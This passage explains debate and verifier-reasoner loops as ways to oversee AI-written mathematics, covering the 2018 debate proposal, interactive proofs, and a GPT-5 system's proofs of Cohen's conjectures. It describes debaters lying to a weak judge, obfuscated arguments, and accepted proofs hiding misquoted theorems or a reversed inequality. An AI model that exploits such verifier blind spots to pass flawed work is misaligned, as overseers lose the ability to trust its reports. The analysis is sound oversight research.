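# Multi-round debate between a verifier and a reasoner as a way of checking AI-generated mathematics

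## The 2018 debate proposal and the ideas it rests on

Multi-round debate between a verifier and a reasoner is a method for checking mathematics that an AI model has written. One model, the reasoner, states a claim and argues for it. A second model, the verifier, questions particular formulas and steps, asks for concrete examples, and then accepts or rejects the claim. The method draws on interactive proofs, which theoretical computer scientists introduced in the 1980s, and on a 2018 proposal by OpenAI researchers for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

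The method is of interest because a model can write a proof that its reader cannot check unaided. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large batch of new results on open problems, all from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that there were 372 problems and that 42% of the results came with a complete certificate of correctness that a computer can check. For the others, readers must rely mainly on the written argument. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen more had needed repairs, a rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. The results cover most broad areas of the subject, so no single mathematician could check them all.

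### Proofs, proof checkers and interactive proofs

A claim here is a statement that is either true or false, such as "there are six primes up to 16". *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) uses the mathematician David Hilbert's exact definition of a proof, which is about a century old. A proof is a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each statement Aᵢ is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The last statement is the one proved. Mathematicians seldom write proofs this way. They publish prose that skips most of the small steps, and readers either fill them in or trust the author.

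A formal proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. The most widely used one is Lean, which dates from 2013. Someone first has to rewrite the proof as code, which Lean then checks. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents formal checking as the solution to a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result.

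A proof checker solves only part of the problem. It cannot check proofs that nobody has formalized. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, also points out that it settles whether the steps follow but not whether the formal statement means what the mathematician wanted to ask. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with complete Lean proofs, and four weeks later experts were still disputing whether the formal version of one of them meant what OpenAI had claimed. People had to read only 55.6 kilobytes of statements, compared with 20.6 megabytes of proofs, but those statements contained 218 definitions written specifically for them.

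An interactive proof replaces a written proof with a conversation. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defined it as an exchange between an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier that can do only quick computations but can flip coins in secret. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The exchange must be complete, meaning that the verifier accepts a true claim when the prover argues honestly, and sound, meaning that the verifier rejects a false claim however the prover argues. Both properties may fail with very small probability.

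Their first example shows what a verifier gains by questioning a prover instead of only reading a proof. The squares of whole numbers not divisible by 7 leave remainders of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, so 3 is not a square in this arithmetic. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not a square. The verifier picks one of these numbers at random, squares it, flips a coin, and multiplies the square by 3 if the coin lands heads. It sends the prover only the remainder and asks how the coin landed. The remainder is 1, 2 or 4 if the square was not multiplied and 3, 5 or 6 if it was, so the prover can always answer correctly. Now suppose the prover makes the same claim about 2, which is a square. Multiplying by 2 only rearranges 1, 2 and 4, so the prover can't tell from the remainder how the coin landed. It has to guess, and the chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

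The exchange is pointless when the modulus is 7, because anyone can list the squares. When the modulus is hundreds of digits long and the verifier does not know its factors, the verifier has no known fast way to decide the question alone, but each round still requires only a few multiplications from the verifier.

The verifier in this example both asks the questions and gives the verdict. The 2018 proposal splits these jobs between a second powerful party, who attacks the first, and a judge, who may be much weaker than either and decides after reading the exchange.

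### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a problem in training. People can train a model by rating its answers, but only while they can tell good answers from bad. Past that point they might ask another model to point out flaws. The flaws may be hard to judge as well, and an alleged flaw can have flaws of its own. If one keeps going in this direction one arrives at a debate, which runs as follows:

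1. Two debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may agree.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing".
5. One debater's win is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

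The debaters learn by self-play, in which copies of one model repeatedly debate each other and adjust to the results, the way AlphaZero learned Go. Since human time is limited, a model trained to predict the judge's decisions can replace the judge in most games. After training, users can skip the debate and use only the opening answers. The idea is that a model trained against a strong opponent will open with the truth, because the truth is easiest to defend. Neither debater is assigned a side, so neither is required to lie.

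The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. They treat this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. They hope that, where the claim holds, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone). Otherwise, the same training rewards whichever falsehood persuades the judge.

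Training might not reach the equilibrium even if the central claim is true. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could prevent it. Both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Irving and colleagues had no theory to rule this out and could point only to the record of self-play in Go, chess and a few other games.

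### How one line of argument can stand for a whole tree

The proposal's running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The debate continues until one of them sees no further way to change the judge's mind and resigns.

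The debate leaves out most of what bears on the question, such as how the beaches compare and what month it is. The full reason for the right answer is a tree containing every possible point, every reply to it and every reply to that, which is too large to show to anyone. The debate follows a single path through this tree. The path is informative because at each turn a debater picks the reply it thinks most likely to win, so if the best available reply loses, the others would have lost too. Go players rely on the same reasoning. The best opening move depends on an astronomical number of possible games, but one game between two strong players is evidence about which move is best, and a novice can count the score.

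The inference requires that debaters stick to their arguments. If Alice, on hearing about Bali, says "wait, no, Hawaii", she loses, even if Hawaii is the best choice of all. Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska, and Alaska was what she had defended. In a conversation between people this would be perverse, since changing one's mind is often the point of talking. In the game, a debater who could switch freely would never have to lose on any path, and the path would then say nothing about the rest of the tree. For the same reason, a debater need refute only one of the opponent's points to win. (Irving and colleagues worry that human judges will find this unintuitive and go on believing an emotionally convincing point after its companion has collapsed.)

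*AI safety via debate* also applies the idea to mathematics. In its example, a proof runs to thousands of pages in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8. Bob answers that the lemma follows immediately from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow their dispute to a single inference. They agree on three statements about functors and adjoints, which are objects from a branch of algebra called category theory, and disagree only about whether a fourth follows from them. A judge who can follow basic mathematical logic can decide that without knowing what a functor is. Alice cannot then switch to another lemma, because she committed to where the *first* mistake was.

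Irving and colleagues expect this story to leave readers uneasy, and it should. It is unclear how well people check the logic of sentences they do not understand, or how often a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. Alice's job is also harder than it seems, because to name the first mistake she has to be right about everything before it.

### From P to PSPACE

To work out precisely how much a weak judge can learn from a debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a fast algorithm H. "Fast" means that H runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. They then gradually increased how much the debaters could say.

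- With no debaters the judge computes H(q) alone. The problems it can solve make up the class P.
- With one statement x from one debater, the judge checks H(q, x). This gives NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check even if they are slow to find. A completed sudoku is the familiar case.
- With a statement from Alice and a reply from Bob, the claim holds if there is an x such that for every y the judge still says yes, in symbols ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Chess players know the pattern as "White has a move to which Black has no good reply". Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" and takes the judge one step up a ladder of classes.
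- If the number of statements may grow with the length of the question, again polynomially, the judge reaches PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves belongs to it.

"AI safety via debate" proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which best play in the debate gives the right answer. The two-line proof uses a textbook result that turns any PSPACE problem into a formula of the form ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). Alice chooses the values after each "there is", Bob chooses those after each "for every", and the judge computes H once at the end. Alice can win against any replies if the formula is true, and Bob can if it is false.

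*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) traces the mathematics behind the 2018 proposal to work by Chandra and others in 1981 and by Feige and Kilian in 1997. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a fast randomized verifier can decide any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single prover, so the judge doesn't strictly need two debaters to get that far. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that Shamir's theorem applies to tasks with exact mathematical definitions and becomes false once the computation may consult a black box, such as a person's opinion. The paper gets around this by making two provers compete. Formalized mathematics is exact enough for Shamir's theorem, but mathematics in prose, where somebody has to judge whether a step is clear, looks more like the black-box case.

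The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues state both assumptions and call their complexity results only analogies. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that, under the first assumption, the honest debater may have to carry out an exponential number of steps to defend a true answer. Theorists have since worked on reducing both the debaters' computation and the judge's work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge has to look at only a logarithmic number of places in the transcript. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol with worst-case guarantees, where its immediate predecessor had only average-case ones. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any theory of such supervision should have learning at its centre. That seems right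 as a criticism of the PSPACE result, which establishes that a winning strategy exists but not whether training would find it.

### Counting the primes up to 16

One example in the 2018 paper, counting the primes up to some large number, illustrates both the power of the method and its drawback. Checking whether one number is prime is quick, but there are far too many numbers to check them all. Counting up to 16 is enough to show how the debate works. The primes in that range are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, so the true count is 6, but a lying debater says it is 7.

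The liar must now give a separate count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 7, or the judge will notice. Because the total is false, at least one half-count is false. The opponent points to it, the liar has to split that half in turn, and so on:

| Range in dispute | Liar's count | True count | Liar's counts for the two halves | Opponent points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
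| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 15 |

After four splits the liar is committed to 15 being prime, and the judge only has to see that 15 is 3 times 5. If the liar had instead claimed in the last step that 16 was prime, the judge would only have to see that 16 is even. Moving the error elsewhere in the range only changes which number the debate ends on. A debater who says 6 at the start can give true counts at every split, so the opponent has no false count to challenge.

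For numbers up to 2ⁿ, the judge does n additions and one primality test. With n = 100, the judge does 100 small sums and one test for a range of more than 10³⁰ numbers. The debaters, however, need their unlimited computing power to find the true counts, since the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps, here about 10¹⁵.

The same halving works for any long deterministic calculation. Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about only one step. If the steps involve chance, this simple version fails, because a liar can choose random outcomes that each look plausible but together give a very unlikely result.

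Prime counting suits debate for two reasons. If the total is false, the count for one of the halves must be false too, and the opponent can find out which by counting. A written proof is loosely similar in the first respect, since an invalid proof has a bad step somewhere, but the opponent may well be unable to find that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues build their protocol around this problem of obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments split into steps so that neither side can find the faulty one.

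### The image test

The only experiment in the 2018 paper used images, not mathematics. Language models at the time were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture, all on the pen stroke. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six randomly chosen pixels and 48.2% of the time from four.

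In the debate, two programs could see the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They then took turns uncovering pixels, six or four in total, and the judge decided which of the two digits fitted those pixels better. The honest program won 88.9% of the games with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

These pairs of figures are not quite directly comparable, because the unaided judge chose among ten digits and the judge in the debate chose between two. But the liar had an advantage too, since the experimenters tried all nine wrong digits for each picture and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. They also ran a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit out of the ten. In that version, the honest side won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, which is still better than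 random pixels but by a much smaller margin. The liar did far better when it could adapt the lie during the game, which is some evidence for the rule against switching arguments.

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that accompanied the paper, describes a version played by people. Two debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. The honest player tended to win, though these were informal games among colleagues. The organizers usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because people take longer to invent a detailed lie than to describe what they see.

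The image test shows very little about mathematics. The lying debater could mislead the judge only by choosing which true pixels to reveal, whereas a step in a proof can be false. The judge also did not follow any reasoning. The experiment did not test whether training makes a debater honest, because the debaters did not learn and the experimenters decided in advance which one would lie. The debaters chose each move by searching through 10,000 possible continuations, with full access to the judge.

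Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a mathematical model in which debaters reveal true facts to a judge, one at a time, for a limited number of rounds. If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, optimal play leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal everything relevant. If it depends on even one more fact, the result can be as wrong as possible. One of their hard cases is a claim that K conditions all hold, because the honest debater has to reveal all K of them without the liar's help.

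A proof has this form, since it is valid only if every step is. In the full debate game, the honest side avoids the difficulty by asserting that all the steps hold and leaving the opponent to name one that does not. This requires debaters to make claims about the argument as a whole and to be bound by what they have said. Kovařík and Carey regard such high-level claims and commitments as critical to the success of debate, but their model does not include them. In the image test, the only commitment was the digit each side named at the start.

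## How a verifier questions a reasoner, round by round

In the 2018 game, a debater who changes arguments loses. The loop that people now run on AI-written proofs works the other way round, because the reasoner's job is to change its proof when the verifier finds something wrong with it. Given a statement T and a limit N on the number of attempts, it runs as follows:

1. The reasoner reads T and writes a proof.
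2. The verifier reads T and the proof and gives a verdict. To reject the proof, it has to say where the fault is and why it is a fault.
3. If the verifier accepts, the loop stops and returns the proof.
4. If the verifier rejects, the reasoner receives T, its last proof and the objections, and writes a new version, which goes back to step 2.
5. After N rejected attempts the loop stops without a proof. T may still be true.

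A proof that the verifier accepts on attempt k has been through k − 1 rounds of challenge and reply, so one accepted on the first attempt has been through none.

Two researchers built a well-documented version in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 plays both parts, and only the instructions differ. The verifier answers yes or no. If it answers no, it must briefly explain every logical flaw it found, and it may not suggest repairs. From the second attempt on, the reasoner must identify the core idea of the existing proof and repair the proof with as few changes as possible. It writes a different proof only if the repair fails. The limit N is 15. After the first verifier reads the proof, a second verifier with slightly different instructions reads it too, to improve the odds of catching a flaw.

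The program uses each instance of GPT-5 for one job and then discards it, so the reasoner on attempt 5 has no record of attempt 3. The developers chose this design because a long exchange would use up the 400,000 tokens of text the model can process at once, and because they suspected that a model with its own wrong proofs in its input would struggle to produce anything different.

Because the verifier may not suggest repairs, it never has to judge its own work. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for research mathematics, has a similar rule for code. Its verifier may run a program to test an identity or a bound, but never to fix the proof.

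A proof that the loop accepts then goes through two checks: someone translates it into Lean with GPT-5's help, and a person confirms that the premises and conclusion of the Lean version match T. That person doesn't, in principle, need to read the proof. But GPT-5 was bad at the translation, and people had to write much of the Lean code themselves.

### An example: consecutive composite numbers

Suppose the reasoner is trying to prove that for every n there are n consecutive composite numbers (numbers with a divisor other than 1 and themselves). It offers the numbers from n! + 1 to n! + n, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. It argues that k divides n!, so k also divides n! + k.

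The verifier tries n = 3. Since 3! = 6, the formula gives 7, 8 and 9, and 7 is prime. The argument works for 8 and 9, which are divisible by 2 and 3. It fails for the first number, where k = 1, because every number is divisible by 1.

The choice of n = 3 matters. Had the verifier started at n = 4, it would have found 25, 26, 27 and 28, all composite. The formula works from n = 4 to n = 10 and fails at n = 11, since 11! + 1 = 39,916,801 is prime. A verifier could easily test those seven values, see no failures and accept a false formula. Asking *why* the first number should be composite would have exposed the fault at any n.

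The reasoner now has to repair its proof. The smallest change is to drop the first number and keep n! + 2 through n! + n, but that leaves only n − 1 numbers, and the claim was about n. So the reasoner replaces n! with (n+1)! and uses the numbers from (n+1)! + 2 through (n+1)! + (n+1). For n = 3, these are 26, 27 and 28.

The verifier asks for a divisor of each number instead of accepting another successful test. The reasoner answers that k runs from 2 to n + 1, so k divides (n+1)! and therefore also (n+1)! + k. Since k is greater than 1 and smaller than (n+1)! + k, that number is composite. For n = 3 the divisors are 2, 3 and 4. There are n values of k from 2 to n + 1, and at n = 1 the formula gives the single number 4, which is composite, so the verifier accepts the argument.

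Now suppose the task had been to find the *first* run of three consecutive composite numbers. The answer is 8, 9, 10, because any three consecutive numbers that start below 8 include 1, 2, 3, 5 or 7. A verifier that sees only the proof about 26, 27 and 28 will still accept it, because it is a valid proof that a run exists, but it doesn't show that the run is the first. For that, the reasoner also has to rule out every earlier run, and the verifier can't discover that this part is missing by asking about 26, 27 and 28.

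The remedy is to show the verifier the original task every time, as step 2 of the loop does. The verifier in *Stellar Colosseum* has to judge each proof against the original problem as well as for internal consistency. When a formal version of the task already exists, a program can ensure that the proof addresses it. In the experiments of *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), the program takes only the body of the model's Lean proof and attaches it to the theorem statement from the dataset, so the model cannot restate or weaken the theorem. When the task exists only in prose, a model or a person has to compare the original with the restated version. *ProofBridge* (2025) uses a second model to check whether the Lean theorem means the same as the original, and allows at most five repairs. The GPT-5 system has a person make the comparison, which seems safer for an open problem.

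### What the GPT-5 system produced

The developers first tested the system on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved five, on attempts 9, 7, 3, 6 and 5, and failed on the sixth. The developers judged all five proofs correct, but only the proof of Problem 3 had a Lean certificate when they reported the results.

The harder test was a list of 66 numbered conjectures from Cohen's *Conjectures about Primes and Cyclic Numbers* (2025). A whole number n is cyclic if it shares no factor above 1 with φ(n), the count of numbers up to n that share no such factor with n. For example, 15 is cyclic because it shares no factor above 1 with φ(15) = 8, but 9 is not cyclic because it shares the factor 3 with φ(9) = 6. Every prime is cyclic, and Cohen asked which facts and conjectures about primes also hold for cyclic numbers.

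The developers' figure of about a third comes from the system's seventeen proofs and three refutations. The mathematician Carl Pomerance had already settled five of these twenty, so fifteen were open. The developers say seventeen were open, but the list they give does not support that count.

"A third" is the share of conjectures for which the verifier accepted an argument, and not all twenty of those arguments are known to be correct. The developers, who are not specialists in the field, judged thirteen correct and two incorrect, and left five undecided because they had mislaid files. They also warn that specialists have rejected some proofs the developers had believed, and have not yet checked the whole list.

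Some of the accepted arguments also prove less than the conjecture. The system refuted Conjecture 59, which is about an inequality, by giving one of finitely many exceptions. The developers call this formally correct but unsatisfactory to any mathematician, who would want to know what happens for large numbers.

The verifier accepted six of the twenty proofs on the first attempt, without challenging anything. It accepted the proof of conjecture 41 only on attempt 15, the last one allowed. Surviving fourteen rounds does not guarantee that a proof is correct, since there are serious mistakes both in proofs accepted that late and in proofs accepted immediately. These mistakes show what a verifier should ask about.

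### What the verifier can ask

Conjecture 17 states that for any k, once n is large enough, there are at least k primes between n² − n and n² and at least k between n² and n² + n. Proving even the case k = 1 would prove Ludvig Oppermann's 1877 conjecture for all large n, and Cohen knew of no confirmed proof of it. The GPT-5 verifier accepted a proof of conjecture 17 on the first attempt, and the developers marked that proof as correct and certified in Lean.

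*Conjectures About Cyclic Numbers* (Le, 2025), by one of the two developers, includes a GPT-5-assisted proof that may differ from the one the verifier accepted. The proof relies on a known theorem about primes in short intervals. As quoted, the theorem states that for every large x and every y up to x^θ, where θ = 23/42, there are more than y/(100 log x) primes between x − y and x. If y = 1, the only whole number the interval leaves to count is x, so the quoted version implies that every large whole number is prime, which is false.

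**The verifier can ask for the source.** The real theorem applies when y is at *least* x^θ, where θ = 23/42. Conjecture 17 needs intervals of length n near n², so y is only x^(1/2). Since 23/42 is greater than 1/2, the theorem does not cover intervals that short, and the proof fails. Anyone who looked up the original theorem would have noticed the error. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of AI proofs in theoretical computer science, has a separate step that compares each statement cited from earlier work with the wording of its source before the final verifier scores the proof.

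**A verifier can ask for an explicit construction.** The accepted proof of conjecture 41 claims along the way that the gap between a large cyclic number x and the next one is never more than about 7.1 × log log log x, which grows extremely slowly. A verifier could ask for the longest run of non-cyclic numbers that anyone can construct. The method is much like the one for composite numbers. No cyclic number is divisible by the square of a prime, and the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a run of any chosen length in which the first number is divisible by 2², the second by 3², the third by 5² and so on, as in 548, 549 and 550. With the first thirteen primes, the run of thirteen begins below 10²⁹, where the claimed limit on the gap is about 10. Longer runs exceed the limit at arbitrarily large x, so the claim is false.

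The mistake is easy to find once you know it exists. The proof correctly shows that a certain quantity is at least 1, then treats it as at most 1 in the next line. The conjecture may still be true. But the verifier reads the whole proof afresh every round, so it is a rather bad sign that fourteen rounds of objections did not expose a reversed inequality.

The developers also list conjecture 41 as certified in Lean. Lean rejects false steps, but it accepts axioms without proof. At first, the developers told the translating program to turn any step it could find by a web search into an axiom. If a misquoted theorem becomes an axiom, Lean can derive false results from it. That may have happened here, though the Lean proof may also have used a different argument from the prose proof.

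*A counterexample to a subadditivity conjecture of Cohen* (Ibarra, 2026) gives an example of a well-checked construction. It disproves conjecture 66, which the GPT-5 system had left unsettled. Call a number n Sophie Germain cyclic if both n and 2n + 1 are cyclic. The conjecture implies that no stretch of m consecutive numbers starting beyond m contains more Sophie Germain cyclic numbers than the stretch from 1 to m. But the 31 numbers from 3,929 to 3,959 include eleven, while the numbers from 1 to 31 include only ten. A reader can check the eleven one at a time. The first, 3,929, is prime, so it is cyclic. Doubling it and adding 1 gives 7,859 = 29 × 271, and φ(7,859) = 28 × 270 = 7,560 shares no factor with 7,859 other than 1, so 7,859 is cyclic too. Ibarra also had Lean list every axiom behind the formal proof, and the list contains only the three standard ones.

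Cohen had searched for counterexamples up to a million and reported none, but an error in the code made the search miss this one, which is well inside that range. So when a reasoner answers a challenge with "I tested this up to a million", the verifier should probably ask to see the program or run its own.

**A verifier should check the quantifiers and the edge cases.** Conjecture 6 is that for *every* n there is a cyclic number between n² and (n+1)². The GPT-5 system's proof works for every n beyond some threshold, and the developers accept that the conjecture remains open for the rest. Le's printed version deals with the rest in a sentence saying that the remaining cases are "checked directly". The verifier should ask which cases those are. Nobody can list them, because the proof gives no value for the threshold. Cohen's computations cover n up to 9,998, which would be enough if the proof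 gave a threshold below that.

The *TCSAlgBench* verifier has a longer list of errors to look for, including circular arguments, unstated hypotheses, and claims that are true only because they apply to nothing. It must also quote or identify each faulty step so that the reasoner knows what to fix. *Stellar Colosseum* adds that the verifier must read to the end even if it finds a fatal gap early. This saves rounds because the reasoner learns of all the problems at once.

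### What the reasoner can answer

The reasoner in the composite-numbers example *repaired* its proof, which is the reply these loops are designed to produce. But a repair is appropriate only if the objection is right. Verifiers sometimes object to correct proofs, and a reasoner that accepts every objection will spoil some of them. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' prose proofs into Lean and checks them step by step. Of 56 fully correct proofs, the system marked eleven as containing an error and four as incomplete.

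The reasoner should also be able to defend a step, by explaining why it holds or by adding the detail the verifier missed. The GPT-5 system makes this harder than necessary because it instructs the reasoner to fix the proof without mentioning that the verifier might be mistaken. Each reasoner is also a new instance, so it has no memory of why the previous one wrote the step that way.

*h1* (2026) describes a system for writing Lean proofs in which a separate model writes notes between attempts for the next reasoner, which has no memory of its own and will treat the notes as authoritative. The model must therefore write "you concluded that the theorem was false" rather than "the theorem is false". It may state as fact only the contents of the proof file, the proof checker's exact response, and technical details the checker has confirmed. Otherwise, later instances would accept an earlier instance's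 wrong guess without question. The same care would make sense when passing on a verifier's objections, since writing "the verifier thinks step 4 fails" instead of "step 4 fails" leaves the reasoner room to defend the step.

Other systems remove mistaken objections before the reasoner has to answer them. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a loop for olympiad problems in which the verifier writes a bug report explaining every issue, and issues that turn out not to be real are removed. That verifier sometimes reported "gaps" so small that a mathematician would not count them. *Theoria* (2026) has a "pedantry filter" for the same purpose. Such filters risk discarding real errors that look minor, such as the reversed inequality in conjecture 41.

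In *Theoria*, the reasoner can also withdraw, since a failed check leads either to a limited number of repairs or to a final refusal to answer. The GPT-5 loop doesn't allow this before the fifteenth attempt, so a reasoner that has run out of good ideas must keep producing proofs that might get past the verifier. This is a drawback for open conjectures, where "I can't prove this" is often the most useful answer a model could give.

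Finally, the reasoner can *change its answer*. A failed proof sometimes shows that the claim is false, and the same loop can then prove its negation. In the GPT-5 system's research mode, where it invents its own conjectures, a separate instance decides whether the finished argument proves or disproves the original statement and reverses the statement if necessary. A person should check that reversal, because the model could change the problem by negating "every n has the property" as "no n has it" instead of "some n lacks it".

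### When to stop

The loop stops when the verifier accepts a proof, so a single miss is enough for a false claim to pass. Suppose that T is false, so that every proof of it is wrong, and that the verifier catches a wrong proof 95% of the time. The reasoner gets fifteen attempts, so if the verifier's misses are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one wrong proof is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. A higher limit on attempts helps the reasoner prove true claims (completeness), but it weakens soundness by giving false claims more chances to pass.

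Requiring several acceptances in a row makes it less likely that a wrong proof is accepted over repeated attempts. If two independent verifiers each miss 5% of wrong proofs, the chance that both accept at least one of fifteen wrong proofs drops to about 4%. The olympiad pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes verification five times.

Repeated checks also reject more correct proofs. If a verifier wrongly objected to a fifth of correct proofs, which is about the rate in *LeanSide*, only about a third would pass five independent checks in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the rest would go back for unnecessary repairs. That extra work may be acceptable for a proof one intends to publish.

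All these figures have the same weakness, which is that five runs of the same model with the same instructions are not independent. If GPT-5 tends to misremember a theorem about primes, the reasoner may misquote it and both verifiers may accept the misquotation. Repeated runs help catch careless errors but are much less useful against a shared misconception. The olympiad pipeline's developers found that running their verifier a few more times would very likely catch a critical error it had missed, but they had no measurements of this. Olympiad problems also need little outside literature, so there is less to misquote.

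A verifier can save computation by questioning the reasoner only when the reasoner seems unsure. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, measure confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its answer. If confidence is low, a second model checks the answer adversarially, and the exchange ends as soon as the first model's confidence recovers. They tested the rule on questions with short answers that a program can extract, including some mathematical ones, but not on proofs. The rule looks risky for proofs because a model can misquote a theorem with complete confidence.

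### How the loop differs from the 2018 game

In the 2018 game, the debaters narrow their dispute until a separate judge, even a weak one, can settle it. In the verifier-reasoner loop, the verifier decides. This makes the loop far easier to run, since no person has to read fifteen versions of a proof, and the verifier can use all its mathematical knowledge. But no third party overrules the verifier's bad objections, and no opponent points out the flaws it misses. The verifier also has to assess the whole proof, while the judge in the game only has to assess one step.

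In an interactive proof, the verifier can catch a lying prover by asking random questions that the prover cannot answer reliably. The GPT-5 verifier only reads and comments, so its resemblance to an interactive proof is weaker than it looks. The verifier's developers are unsure whether the comparison is more than an analogy.

The debate game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, but the verifier-reasoner loop has no winner or loser. Both models have fixed weights and follow written instructions, and even the *TCSAlgBench* verifier is "adversarial" only because its instructions use the word. The loop doesn't reward the verifier for inventing flaws or the reasoner for hiding them, which is an advantage. But it doesn't reward the verifier for searching hard either, and the six proofs the verifier accepted at first sight suggest that this matters. The loop can also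 unintentionally favour persuasive mistakes, because it discards each version the verifier objects to and keeps the first one the verifier accepts, even if that version contains a well-hidden error.

The two schemes differ most in how they treat a reasoner that changes its argument. Under the 2018 rules, the reasoner with the formula n! + 1 would have lost as soon as the verifier found the prime 7, although the claim was true and the repair took one line. The loop lets the reasoner keep what was good in its first attempt, as mathematicians do, which helps a great deal when a true claim has a clumsy first proof. But the verifier can no longer infer from one line of argument that the whole tree is sound, because that inference holds only if debaters stick to their arguments. Each revision is a new proof, so earlier rounds are only weak evidence about it, and the verifier has to reread all of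 it because a repair in one place can break something elsewhere.

A possible compromise is to let the reasoner change its proof but not the statement, and to require it to list every step it changed. The verifier could then focus on those steps and any that depend on them. The GPT-5 system partly does this by asking for minimal changes, but its verifier receives only the statement and the current proof, so it cannot tell what has changed.

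Irving and colleagues meant their debate game mainly as a way to train models, after which users could skip the debate. The loop between verifier and reasoner runs afresh for each theorem and does not train the models. Two researchers could therefore build one on a model they had no means of retraining. Its user also receives a proof that a verifier has at least examined, whereas a user of the trained debater might see only an answer. But with one reasoner and up to two verifiers per attempt, a single conjecture can take 45 calls to the model, and earlier runs do not reduce the number needed for the next conjecture.

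## Theory: what questioning can guarantee, and flaws that neither side can find

If a false claim gets past each round of questioning with probability s, and the rounds are independent, it gets past all T rounds with probability s^T. With s = 0.5 and T = 5, that is 1/32, or about 3%, so a verifier that misses half the flaws in each round becomes fairly reliable after five.

Now suppose the verifier can never detect 20% of flaws and has a 50% chance of detecting each of the others in each round. After five rounds it has missed all of the undetectable flaws and 1/32 of the rest, so it accepts 0.2 + 0.8/32 = 22.5% of false claims. After ten rounds the figure is 20.1%, and no number of rounds brings it below 20%.

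Measuring a single round would not reveal the problem. This verifier passes 60% of false claims in the first round, so if rounds were independent, 0.6⁵, or about 8%, would survive five rounds. The actual share is higher because each round leaves a larger proportion of claims whose flaws the verifier cannot detect. After five rounds, eight out of nine surviving false claims have such a flaw, and a sixth round would stop only one in eighteen of the survivors. When one model plays both reasoner and verifier, the flaws it cannot detect include those caused by any theorem it misremembers.

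### What a guarantee over many rounds requires

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out what can replace independence. Their reasoner is a language model with unlimited computing power, and their verifier is a person with limited time who sometimes makes mistakes. The claim stays fixed throughout. In each round the person asks for some detail and checks it, and the guarantee requires four things:

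- A false claim passes a correctly executed check with probability at most q, whatever has happened so far and whatever the reasoner answers.
- The person executes the check correctly with probability at least c, again whatever the reasoner has written.
- If the claim is true, an adequate answer always passes a correctly executed check.
- The person fixes the standard for acceptance in advance, and an exchange without errors can reach it before the rounds run out.

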